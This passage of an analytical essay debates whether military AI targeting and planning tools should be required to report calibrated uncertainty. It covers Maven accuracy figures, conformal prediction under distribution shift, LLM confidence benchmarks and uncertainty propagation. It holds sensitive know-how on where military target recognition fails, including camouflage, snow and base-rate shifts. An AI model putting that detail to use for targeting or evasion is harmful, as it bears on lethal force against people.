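| The software labels no more than 1 civilian truck in 100 as a launcher | Error counts on images that the developer has never seen |
| Its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it passes the doubtful cases to the crew | A calibration test, and a count of the cases it passes on |
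| Crews reject at least 9 in 10 of the false labels | Simulator trials with real crews and planted errors |
| The software warns the crew when conditions differ from those of the tests | Trials with snow, darkness, camouflage netting and a damaged camera |
| All of this remains true in service | Checks of recorded missions, and new tests after each software update |

If the software mislabels 1 truck in 100 and crews miss 1 in 10 of those errors, 1 truck in 1,000 will stay mislabeled. That multiplication is valid only if crews catch the software's errors equally well whatever caused them, but a truck that is hard for the software to identify may well be hard for the crew too. So the case also needs a test of the software and the crew together. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no mistakes among 3,000 trucks would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a test of that size with no mistakes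 would be fairly strong evidence that the system meets the claim.

The claim in this case depends on uncertainty quantification, which supplies the evidence about stated probabilities and may help the software notice unfamiliar conditions. A case for the F-16 fault-code reader might not need an uncertainty figure, but Reed would still require one.

This flexibility would let a contractor omit the claim about stated probabilities, and the omission would stand unless a reviewer noticed it. Kapusta and colleagues do not mention uncertainty quantification, and they leave the methods of assessment to the developer and their organisation. Reed's rule is cruder, but a contractor could not comply with it while leaving out quantified uncertainty.

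The Pentagon also could not simply switch to whole-system testing. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and that operational units lacked the equipment and trained people to monitor and retrain models. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no proven replacement. The official also asked how much testing is enough. The committee answered only in general terms, saying that the amount depends on urgency, users' needs, and the risks of acting and of not acting.

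### The operator's one bad output

A system can pass every test in the table and still be wrong about the truck now on the screen, and the operator cannot learn this from the test report. This is the main reply from advocates of uncertainty quantification, and it identifies a real gap in the testers' position. CSET's *Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”* says that good uncertainty estimates can reduce people's over-reliance on AI outputs and make harmful actions less likely in unusual circumstances, but that existing methods are imperfect.

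The National Academies study partly supports the reply. Its committee is certain that fielded models will meet conditions not represented in their training data, and it wants fielded systems to carry instruments that alert users to a possible attack or an unexpected drop in performance. An assurance case is valid only within the system's defined scope, so someone or something has to tell the crew when the drone has left that scope.

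A written list of tested conditions partly serves this purpose. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) urged evaluators to give operators such information. A crew can check the list when it sees that snow has fallen, but it can't see that the enemy has fitted a new type of netting or that the camera has drifted slightly out of adjustment.

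Still, a light that comes on when the images look unfamiliar might warn the crew as well as a number on every output would, and designers could add the light only where the assurance case calls for it. Neither a number nor a light helps when the software's output is wrong with high confidence.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's current leaders emphasize the risks of delay. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". He tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave entirely as intended.

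Hegseth argues that forces cannot work with models that are months or years old. He directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors so the latest models can reach users within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He counts testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow fielding, and he creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

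This reflects a theory of learning as well as impatience. Hegseth wants units to try AI tools in continuous field experiments, report back within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Later funding would depend mainly on how much people use a tool and what it does for the mission. On this view, most models would be out of date by the time they finished a long certification process.

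The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, adds the argument about rivals. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept deploying their own with little regard for human oversight. It also states that AI can help protect troops and make operations precise enough to limit harm to civilians. Neither document says outright that delay leads to deaths, but it is easy to infer, because if AI protects soldiers and civilians, delaying it leaves them less protected.

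By this reasoning, Reed's standard would be one more barrier, because it would be a new universal mandate. But the memorandum supports testing more than its opening suggests. Assurance is one of its four pillars, and it orders officials to submit standardised methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. It does not mention uncertainty quantification, but it would allow those methods to include a calibration test. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deadline to the memorandum, but the 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

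The argument about lives assumes that the tool would reduce mistaken strikes. Suppose an army makes 10 mistaken strikes a month, and a new AI tool would reduce them to 6. Holding the tool back for six months to prepare uncertainty figures would result in 24 more mistaken strikes. If the figures later prevented one mistaken strike a month, it would take two years to make up for the delay. But if the tool would raise mistaken strikes to 12 a month, the same delay would prevent 12 in total. Without a test under realistic conditions, nobody knows whether the tool would reduce mistaken strikes or increase them.

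The National Academies committee accepts much of the case for speed. It warns that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would probably cause unnecessary delays, and that a narrow specification could lead the Air Force to discard a system that had performed better than expected. It recommends that the Air Force ["field to learn"], which means giving users a capability early and improving it with their feedback. But a certified team would first have to test the capability rigorously enough, and the committee leans towards caution until the Air Force has more experience with AI.

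### What the numbers cost

Producing uncertainty figures also takes computing time, communications and labelled data. The amounts differ so much between methods that a single estimate would mean little. Suppose a processor on the drone needs 20 milliseconds to run its classifier once and must do any repeated runs one after another.

| Method | Runs per image | Time per image | Distance a truck covers meanwhile at 60 km/h |
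|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling or conformal prediction | 1 | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 100 ms | 1.7 m |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 30 repetitions | 30 | 600 ms | 10 m |

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction use the scores from a single run of the model, so they add negligible time. The other methods need repeated runs, which are a serious burden on a small aircraft. More processors would reduce the delay, but the National Academies committee notes that systems in the field face tight limits on size, weight and power. Computing hardware also varies so widely between Air Force platforms that installing it often requires costly work on each one.

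Transmitting the probabilities takes little bandwidth. If the software stores each probability in two bytes and reports 20 of them for each of 10 vehicles, 10 times a second, the stream amounts to 32 kilobits per second. Sending images back to check and update the calibration involves far more data. Two thousand images of two megabytes each would occupy a link of one megabit per second for almost nine hours.

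Many commercial tools for maintaining models need a constant, fast connection, which the committee expects the Air Force to lack in most places where it operates, especially in a crisis. Some units would therefore need computers close to the fighting, and people there who can retrain and retest models.

Labelled data may be the largest expense. Conformal prediction typically uses about 500 labelled cases, so an evaluator who wanted a separate check for each combination of four regions, three kinds of weather and two sensors would need 12,000. At five minutes per image, an analyst would spend 1,000 hours labelling them. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that statistical confidence in a military AI system may take thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. They concede that this slows deployment and costs money, but think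 the potential consequences of failure in combat justify it. Brown and colleagues report that evaluators have sometimes judged collecting more data too expensive, but give no figures.

However, the labelling does not have to be repeated for every update. An evaluator can use the same 12,000 images to calibrate the next model, provided its developer has not trained on them. There is some evidence from Project Maven that this saves time. One company's system for running new models against withheld test data cut evaluation there from months to hours. For a classifier working in familiar conditions, a calibration check could easily fit into a 30-day schedule. New terrain or a new type of target would still require new labels.

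A check is harder to define for the general-purpose models that Hegseth's 30-day target is aimed at. They answer in free text, so an evaluator has no fixed list of labels to count.

These burdens are a stronger argument against Reed's universal rule than against uncertainty quantification in general. Spending 1,000 hours of an analyst's time on a targeting classifier may be justified, but spending as much on every sensor and maintenance reader in the armed forces would be much harder to defend.

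### Tools that users abandon

Advocates of uncertainty figures answer the demand for speed by arguing that fielding a tool quickly gains nothing if people won't use it. Browne and Bailey observe that an advanced targeting assistant is useless when operators distrust its recommendations and ignore them. Kane and Chaudhry argue that if the Pentagon shortens evaluation to meet the 30-day target, nobody will have mapped how a model fails, and operators will learn to distrust it and bypass it. They add that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which suggests that removing requirements does not by itself produce working systems.

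Both papers assert this pattern without measuring it, and in the most prominent recent case, US Central Command evidently did not bypass the tool. Kane and Chaudhry themselves report that the command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Hegseth's strategy also addresses abandonment, since a tool that people stopped using would score badly on usage and lose its funding. But usage can be just as high for a tool that people have stopped checking as for one they rightly trust. At 86 seconds per target, unchecked use is at least as worrying as abandonment.

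The argument from abandonment is also too weak to support Reed's conclusion. It shows that users need some way to judge a tool, but training, a published test record or a list of tested conditions might give them one without a figure on each output.

### Four questions of fact

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement. Reed's examples assume that the answer to each of four questions is yes, and the cases for the other two positions depend on the same answers.

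1. *Are the numbers right in war?* If they drift without warning when conditions change, operators are better off with a tested system and a plain statement of its limits.
2. *Do they survive being combined?* If nobody can calculate a sound figure for a whole chain of systems, only a test of the complete chain can show how often it goes wrong.
3. *Do people decide better with them?* If operators misread the figures or stop checking, the requirement costs time and money and may cause harm. If the figures help operators to catch errors, system tests alone leave out something useful.
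4. *Can a threshold on them authorise action?* If a minimum certainty reliably kept mistakes within a set limit, uncertainty figures would let commanders hand over more decisions sooner, and the advocates of speed would have their own reason to require them.

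## Are the numbers right in the conditions of war?

In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program that recognised missiles in sensor data. The first sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The program then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said in Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program was right about 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

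The 90% was the program's own rating of its answers, though the headline might suggest it was a measured success rate. It was also a single value rather than a range, so HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* is wrong to call it a "confidence interval". Simpson did not explain how the program calculated the figure. If it was an average of raw softmax scores, perhaps nobody had compared it with outcomes. He also did not say how many images there were, so both percentages are rough.

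Both sides of the argument over Reed's proposal can cite this case. Her supporters can point out that a calibration check on overhead images would have exposed a gap of 65 percentage points before anyone relied on the program. Her critics can reply that the program already did what a universal rule would demand, since it attached a number to its output, and the number made bad answers look good. These readings are compatible, but the two sides disagree about whether anyone can check the number for the conditions in which it will matter. Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", and more overhead images would probably have helped with overhead views but not with the next change in conditions.

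### Accuracy figures from Project Maven

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven also vary greatly with conditions. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections were wrong when special operators first used Maven's software in Somalia. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with snow and with tanks without turrets, and long after deployment it still made ten false detections per square kilometre.

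Air Force Times reported in March 2026 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Airwars links the figure below 30% to desert terrain, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

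These figures describe accuracy, and none of the accounts includes the confidence scores that Maven's models produced. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 70% to 30% stays calibrated if its predicted probabilities drop equally far. The figures show that a test in one country is a poor guide to performance in another, but they can't show whether the confidence scores would have warned an operator of the drop.

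The numbers may also be out of date. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the Maven Smart System performs dramatically better than it did in 2024. But CSIS distinguishes this platform, which displays detections alongside other intelligence, from the recognition models that produce them. Its 2024 baseline is an assessment of how few staff a targeting team needed, and it gives no newer accuracy figure for the recognition models.

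### How a correct number goes wrong

The simplest cause of miscalibration in war is a change in how common the targets are. Classifier A, from the table of invented figures near the start, is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half the vehicles are missile launchers. Its top band, where the stated probabilities average 95%, contains 95 of the 500 launchers (19%) and 5 of the 500 other vehicles (1%).

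Suppose the Air Force moves A to a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, and launchers and trucks look exactly as they did in the test. Of the next 10,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers, and A puts 19 of them in the top band. It also puts 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles there, which is 99. The operator sees 118 vehicles marked 95%, but only 19 of them, or 16%, are launchers.

The same sum works with odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 when launchers and other vehicles are equally common. On the new road the starting odds are 1 to 99, so

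19 × 1/99 = 0.19, and 0.19 / (1 + 0.19) = 16%.

Anyone who knows the new share of launchers can correct the score this way without changing the model. The corrected figure is 68% if launchers make up one vehicle in ten, and 2% if they make up one in a thousand. But a commander who sends a drone to find launchers rarely knows how many there are, and a tenfold mistake about their number changes the figure greatly. The problem is likely to be common, because testers need enough targets to measure anything and so have good reason to fill a test set with them.

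A change in the images can make the scores wrong in a different way. A classifier gives every image one of its labels, even an image unlike any in its training data. The softmax score depends on how far apart the network's internal totals for the labels are. A picture from a new angle can push those totals far apart, giving a score close to 100% for no good reason, even though no training image resembled it. Something like this may have happened in Simpson's test.

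Objects missing from the training data cause a more basic problem. If a classifier's labels are launcher, fuel truck and crane, its three probabilities add up to 100% for every image, even one of a combine harvester. An "80% launcher" on the screen therefore means "80% launcher, if this is one of the three", and doesn't indicate how likely the object is to be one of the three. Adding a fourth label, "other", helps with the kinds of objects that the developer thought to collect images of for that label.

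Engineers have known about this problem since at least 2005, the date of *Practical measures of confidence for acoustic identification of ground vehicles*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper on ground sensors that identify vehicles by sound. The paper points out that developers often cannot collect enough examples of everything that is not a target, so they have to make assumptions, and the meaning of the confidence figure changes with those assumptions.

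A separate measure of unfamiliarity helps, but imperfectly. Valdenegro-Toro describes a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was a usable signal on average, but it was very low for some of the clothes and high for some ordinary digits, so no cut-off separates the two groups cleanly.

A building's use can change while its appearance in imagery stays the same. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had prepared the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former officials have blamed people rather than AI. An uncertainty figure for the image would not have caught such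 a mistake, because the software could identify the building perfectly even if the record attached to it was ten years old.

Finally, an enemy tries to cause errors. Calibration describes frequencies in a particular population of cases, and in war the enemy helps to choose those cases. Once an enemy learns what a recogniser misses or confuses, cases that were rare in the test become common in use. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. Frequencies measured against last year's camouflage may not hold when the camouflage changes.

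### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction seems to offer a way out, because its coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model. For a new image X with true label Y, the method produces a list of labels C(X) such that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted miss rate, for example 10%. The condition is exchangeability, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, defines precisely: reordering the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

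The proof adds one new image to the 500 calibration images from the procedure described earlier, each scored by how badly the model was wrong. If all 501 images are exchangeable, the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The cut-off is the 451st lowest calibration score, so the new score falls at or below it with probability 451/501, which is just over 90%.

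That argument uses only the new image's place in the ranking, not its content, so the 90% is an average over all the images that might turn up and all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With a particular calibration set of 500, the true coverage is typically within a percentage point or two of 90%.

Average coverage can be much higher than coverage on hard cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vehicles are in the open and 100 are under netting. If the lists contain the right label for 95% of the vehicles in the open and 45% of those under netting, overall coverage is exactly 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a smaller gap in simulations. Several methods achieved about 90% coverage overall but between 73% and 82% on the hard cases, even though their lists for those cases were more than twice as long.

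A developer would prefer a guarantee for each image, but no method working from a finite sample can give one for every input, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) notes. The exact image on the screen has almost certainly never occurred before, and without assumptions about how similar images behave, the calibration data are consistent with any label for it. To guarantee a 90% chance of listing the correct label for every image, however images and labels were related, a method would have to include each possible label at least 90% of the time, which would make its lists useless.

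Weaker guarantees are possible. A developer who calibrates separately on netted and uncovered vehicles can guarantee 90% for each group, but this needs more labelled data and works only for groups that someone thought of in advance.

### Repairing the guarantee when conditions change

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs. If snowy images are three times as common in use as in the calibration set, each snowy calibration image counts three times. The guarantee holds again if the weights are correct, only the mix has changed, and every kind of input in use also appears in the calibration data.

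The developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. This requires images from the new conditions but no labels for them, which is attractive for a military user. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) tried this on photographs of 182 wildlife species, with cameras at new locations. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 80% target, while the weighted versions averaged about 80%. Results on microscope images of cells in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) were less encouraging. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target by 5.4 percentage points on average, standard weighting by 4.0, and the paper's own method by 1.6.

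Online versions adjust their cut-off as results come in, loosening it after each miss and tightening it slightly after each hit. Over a long sequence, the miss rate settles near the target even if an opponent chooses the data. But the method needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A tracker can get it, because the next radar return shows where the aircraft went. For a truck that a missile has just destroyed, the answer may arrive months later or never. The method can also miss several times in a row when conditions change, because it controls only the long-run average, and that may be when a commander most needs the figure.

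### What recent benchmarks found

Earlier studies consistently found that image classifiers become less accurate and worse calibrated as images deteriorate. Newer studies disagree more than one might expect about how severe these effects are for current models and methods.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested conformal lists on a standard collection of photographs with noise, blur and weather effects added at five levels of severity. Lists with a 90% coverage target achieved about 80% at the mildest level and about 30% at the worst. Weighting improved coverage in every case. By contrast, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes two shifts, in online comments and product reviews, that changed coverage by less than one percentage point. Because a shift in the data doesn't always reduce coverage, detecting one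 doesn't by itself show that the figures are wrong.

How well calibration holds up under shift also depends on the model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older image classifiers with current ones. On a new set of photographs, calibration error was higher than on the original set for the older models but lower for the current ones. The current models' calibration also stayed fairly stable on deliberately difficult photographs. These results are evidence against the claim that calibration always collapses under shift, but they are only partly reassuring. A model that is underconfident on easy images will appear better calibrated when harder images lower its accuracy, and the next shift could lower it further.

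Researchers also differ on whether calibrating a model with familiar data improves its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) found that it can make them worse. *TrustMix* (2026), a method that also uses only familiar data, had the lowest or joint lowest calibration error on three image collections at the highest level of corruption. Its advantage was less consistent on a second measure, which also rewards informative probabilities.

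The most detailed recent test concerns measured quantities instead of labels. Lawal and colleagues applied 12 methods to seven engineering datasets, among them a ship's gas turbine, jet engines with a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. They tuned every method on data from before the shift, as a developer would have to before a war. Each interval was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. Five of the methods show the pattern:

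| Method | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Interval width under severe shift, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal prediction on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
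| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 88% of answered cases | 36% |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose intervals widen with distance from the training data, which explains both its better coverage and its wide intervals. In one run on the ship's turbine, it covered every value with intervals twice as wide as the range of the data. Weighted conformal prediction did well under severe shift by abstaining on 85% of cases. For five of the seven datasets, the severe shift went beyond anything in the training data, and there the method abstained on 98% of cases. Abstaining is right when the training data don't support a prediction, but a system that passes nearly every case to its crew is not much help in a battle.

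Two findings bear directly on military tests. The air-quality sensor's models were trained on data up to the end of November and then run through the winter. The Gaussian process's intervals covered at least 93% of values in held-out hours from the earlier period, but only 69% to 74% from December to March. The data shifted with the season, so validation in the earlier months did not reveal the problem. Across all the datasets, improvements from tuning on the old data had almost no correlation (0.04) with performance under severe shift.

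Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 points when readings from the same jet engine were in both the training and calibration sets, even without any shift. Frames from a single drone flight resemble each other, as readings from one engine do. An evaluator who splits frames at random will therefore report figures that are too good, and should hold back whole flights instead.

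None of these datasets contains an enemy, and few public tests contain military targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, still lists uncertainty quantification and unfamiliar targets among topics for future research. The ensemble in Lawal and colleagues' test produced intervals that were too narrow under severe shift, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger, so an engineer could still have used them to decide which outputs to check first.

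### Can anyone separate noise from ignorance?

Much of the practical case for uncertainty figures depends on distinguishing aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) from epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). An operator could use the distinction to decide whether to wait for haze to clear or to distrust the model altogether. Researchers disagree about whether current methods can make this distinction.

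*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that uncertainty due to noise often cannot be separated from uncertainty due to a model's ignorance. It cites experiments in which estimates of noise detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance did, and estimates of ignorance predicted disagreement among human annotators as well as estimates of noise did. If the two labels were accurate, estimates of ignorance should be better at the first task and estimates of noise at the second. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that the estimate of ignorance can vanish as a network grows large, so a reading of zero may reflect the network's size rather than how much it knows.

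The opposing view is that the fault lies in the design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) proposes separate parameters and training targets for the two kinds of uncertainty. The epistemic estimate is trained on prediction errors, and the aleatoric estimate on persistent disagreement over labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without loss of accuracy, and the aleatoric estimate followed the annotators' disagreement.

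That result is promising, but it requires several people's labels for the same images, which most datasets don't have. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) similarly notes that existing datasets don't provide the true aleatoric uncertainty, so estimates can't be checked against it. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) built 13 partly synthetic datasets in which the true values are known. They also observe that the field has no universally accepted definition of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

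A military buyer therefore gets a field marked "epistemic uncertainty" whose label nobody can verify on real battlefield images. *Position* recommends starting from the task, such as abstention, and choosing the estimate that works best for it. Whatever the developer calls the estimate, a tester can leave one type of vehicle out of the training data and count how often the system flags it.

### Free text and language models

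It is harder even to say what a language model's uncertainty is about. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of that exact wording. "The bridge can carry a tank" and "A tank can cross the bridge" make the same claim, but the model divides its probability between them and many other versions, so the probability of any one version may be low only because the claim can be worded in many ways.

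As a substitute, developers commonly ask the model to state a percentage, ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning, or break its text into separate claims that someone can check. In each case, a person has to define what counts as a correct answer before anyone can measure calibration.

Tests in 2026 of the confidence percentages that models state gave very mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used a small private set of multiple-choice questions and the Brier score, for which lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was if anything underconfident, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, so a buyer cannot assume that an update will improve the figures.

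*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions from supplied evidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. An operator could not have used the percentages to find the wrong answers, because they were high for nearly every answer. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

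The gap was much larger on difficult work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It gave the 87 valid problems an average chance of 61.7% and solved 9 of them, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Solving nine open problems is still remarkable. The model also looks more overconfident on this list than it would on a random one, because it left out every problem it rated below 50%. But a planner who asks a model for its most promising ideas makes the same kind of selection.

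Here too, the model's percentages were useful for ranking which problems to try first, but as probabilities they were wrong by a factor of six. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

### Strike plans and the DASH experiments

An evaluator can assess whether a strike plan would work, even though there is no single correct plan to compare it with. The evaluator can ask whether the aircraft has enough fuel, whether the weapon suits the target, and whether experienced officers judge the plan viable. A tool could give a probability that the answer to each question is yes.

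The Air Force's 2025 experiments show why it matters whether the numbers are right. In DASH-2, held that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

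Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in 16 minutes, but not all the AI plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better.

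The accounts are compatible, since human planners make mistakes too. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and at 70% validity about 90 of the 300 would not work. The published accounts give no confidence figure for individual plans. A tool that marked every plan 70% would have been calibrated, like classifier C, but would not have helped planners find the 90 bad plans. And if a tool did not account for cloud when it chose the weapon, its confidence estimate would probably have left out cloud too.

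A later experiment, DASH-3, went better. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of the human plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that this tool was the best from six companies, that its developers had carefully prepared the data, and that the operators faced problems outside their normal training. Henley also notes that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The result is impressive, but it does not show that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described.

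### What testers can verify before combat

Testers can check a claim of calibration if it specifies the conditions it covers. They can collect new images from those sensors, places and weather, hold back whole flights for testing, and compare the stated confidence with how often the outputs are right. The standard would have to specify how many images they need. Testers can also stage changes such as a new camera angle, a damaged lens, snow, or a type of vehicle that the developer never saw. Simpson's test was useful because it found the 65-point gap before anyone used the program in combat. The same trials show whether outputs with higher stated confidence are at least right more often than the rest.

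Some claims depend on facts that emerge only in the field. For example, a correction for the share of launchers is sound if intelligence staff have estimated that share correctly. Software can raise an alarm when incoming images differ from the calibration set. This would detect snow or a new sensor, but not a barracks that has become a school, because the building would look the same.

No test before combat can establish that a 95% figure is right for the particular vehicle on the screen, or that it will hold in conditions the testers did not stage, including deceptions the enemy has not yet invented. Nobody can therefore check a contractor's claim that a figure is "valid in all conditions."

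Calibration is easier to check for Reed's space catalogue than for most targeting systems. An object in orbit usually comes round again, so a later observation can confirm or correct the match, and analysts can recalculate the calibration as they go. They can rarely check the identification of a vehicle this way after a missile has destroyed it.

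## Can uncertainty be carried through a chain of systems?

Even if every component in Reed's drone example reports a calibrated figure, software still has to combine those figures into the single percentage she promises the mission commander. Metrologists have a standard equation for combining uncertainties. It works well for positions and distances, but most of the figures in the example describe something else, such as whether a label is right.

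### The propagation formula

When software calculates a result y from inputs x₁ to xₙ with a function f, the uncertainty of the result is approximately given by

u²(y) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- u(y) is the standard uncertainty of the result, and u(xᵢ) that of input number i.
- ∂f/∂xᵢ is a partial derivative: how fast the result changes when xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed.
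- u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance of two inputs' errors. It equals r × u(xᵢ) × u(xⱼ), where the correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Unrelated errors have an r of 0, and errors that always rise and fall together have an r of 1.
- The first Σ adds up all the inputs, and the second adds up every pair of inputs once.

Imagine locating a vehicle on a straight road by adding two distances, from a checkpoint to a bridge and from the bridge to the vehicle. Their standard uncertainties are 3 metres and 4 metres. In a plain sum both derivatives are 1, so

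u²(y) = 3² + 4² + 2 × r × 3 × 4 = 25 + 24r.

The uncertainty of the vehicle's position is 5 metres if the errors are independent, but 7 metres if a laboratory adjusted both rangefinders against the same faulty reference, so that they always read long or short together.

Correlation can also reduce the combined uncertainty. The gap between two vehicles, both measured from the checkpoint, is a difference, so one derivative is −1 and a positive covariance is subtracted from the total. If the two uncertainties are again 3 and 4 metres and the errors are fully correlated, the gap is uncertain by only 1 metre, because most of the shared error cancels. Software that ignored correlation would report 5 metres in all of these cases.

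A tag on each piece of data does not supply the covariances, because each covariance describes a pair of inputs, and twenty inputs have 190 pairs. Reed would leave operators to look for correlations in the metadata, but stored readings mostly show whether the readings move together, not whether their errors do. Two cameras that follow the same truck will agree because they are tracking the same object. Finding out whether their errors also move together requires knowing where the truck really was.

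### Where Reed's use of the formula breaks down

Reed bases her mathematics on this equation, although she doesn't print it. She considers its most important property to be that it doesn't depend on the exact form of the relationship between inputs and result. The same equation does work for any smooth function, but calculating u(y) requires the derivatives. An engineer can get those from a known function, or by changing each input slightly and rerunning the software.

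Neither is possible for Reed's equation for a military operation, in which success is a function of observation, orientation, speed of decision and speed of action. She calls it emblematic and leaves the choice of correct formulae to further study.

Even with a known function, the formula is a straight-line approximation. Suppose a drone is flying at 1,000 metres with its camera pointing 80 degrees away from straight down. On flat ground, the target is 5,671 metres away, measured along the ground. If the camera angle is uncertain by 1 degree, the formula gives plus or minus 579 metres, but an error of 1 degree actually puts the target 643 metres farther away or 527 metres nearer. Many users could accept that discrepancy, but it grows quickly as the camera tilts towards the horizon.

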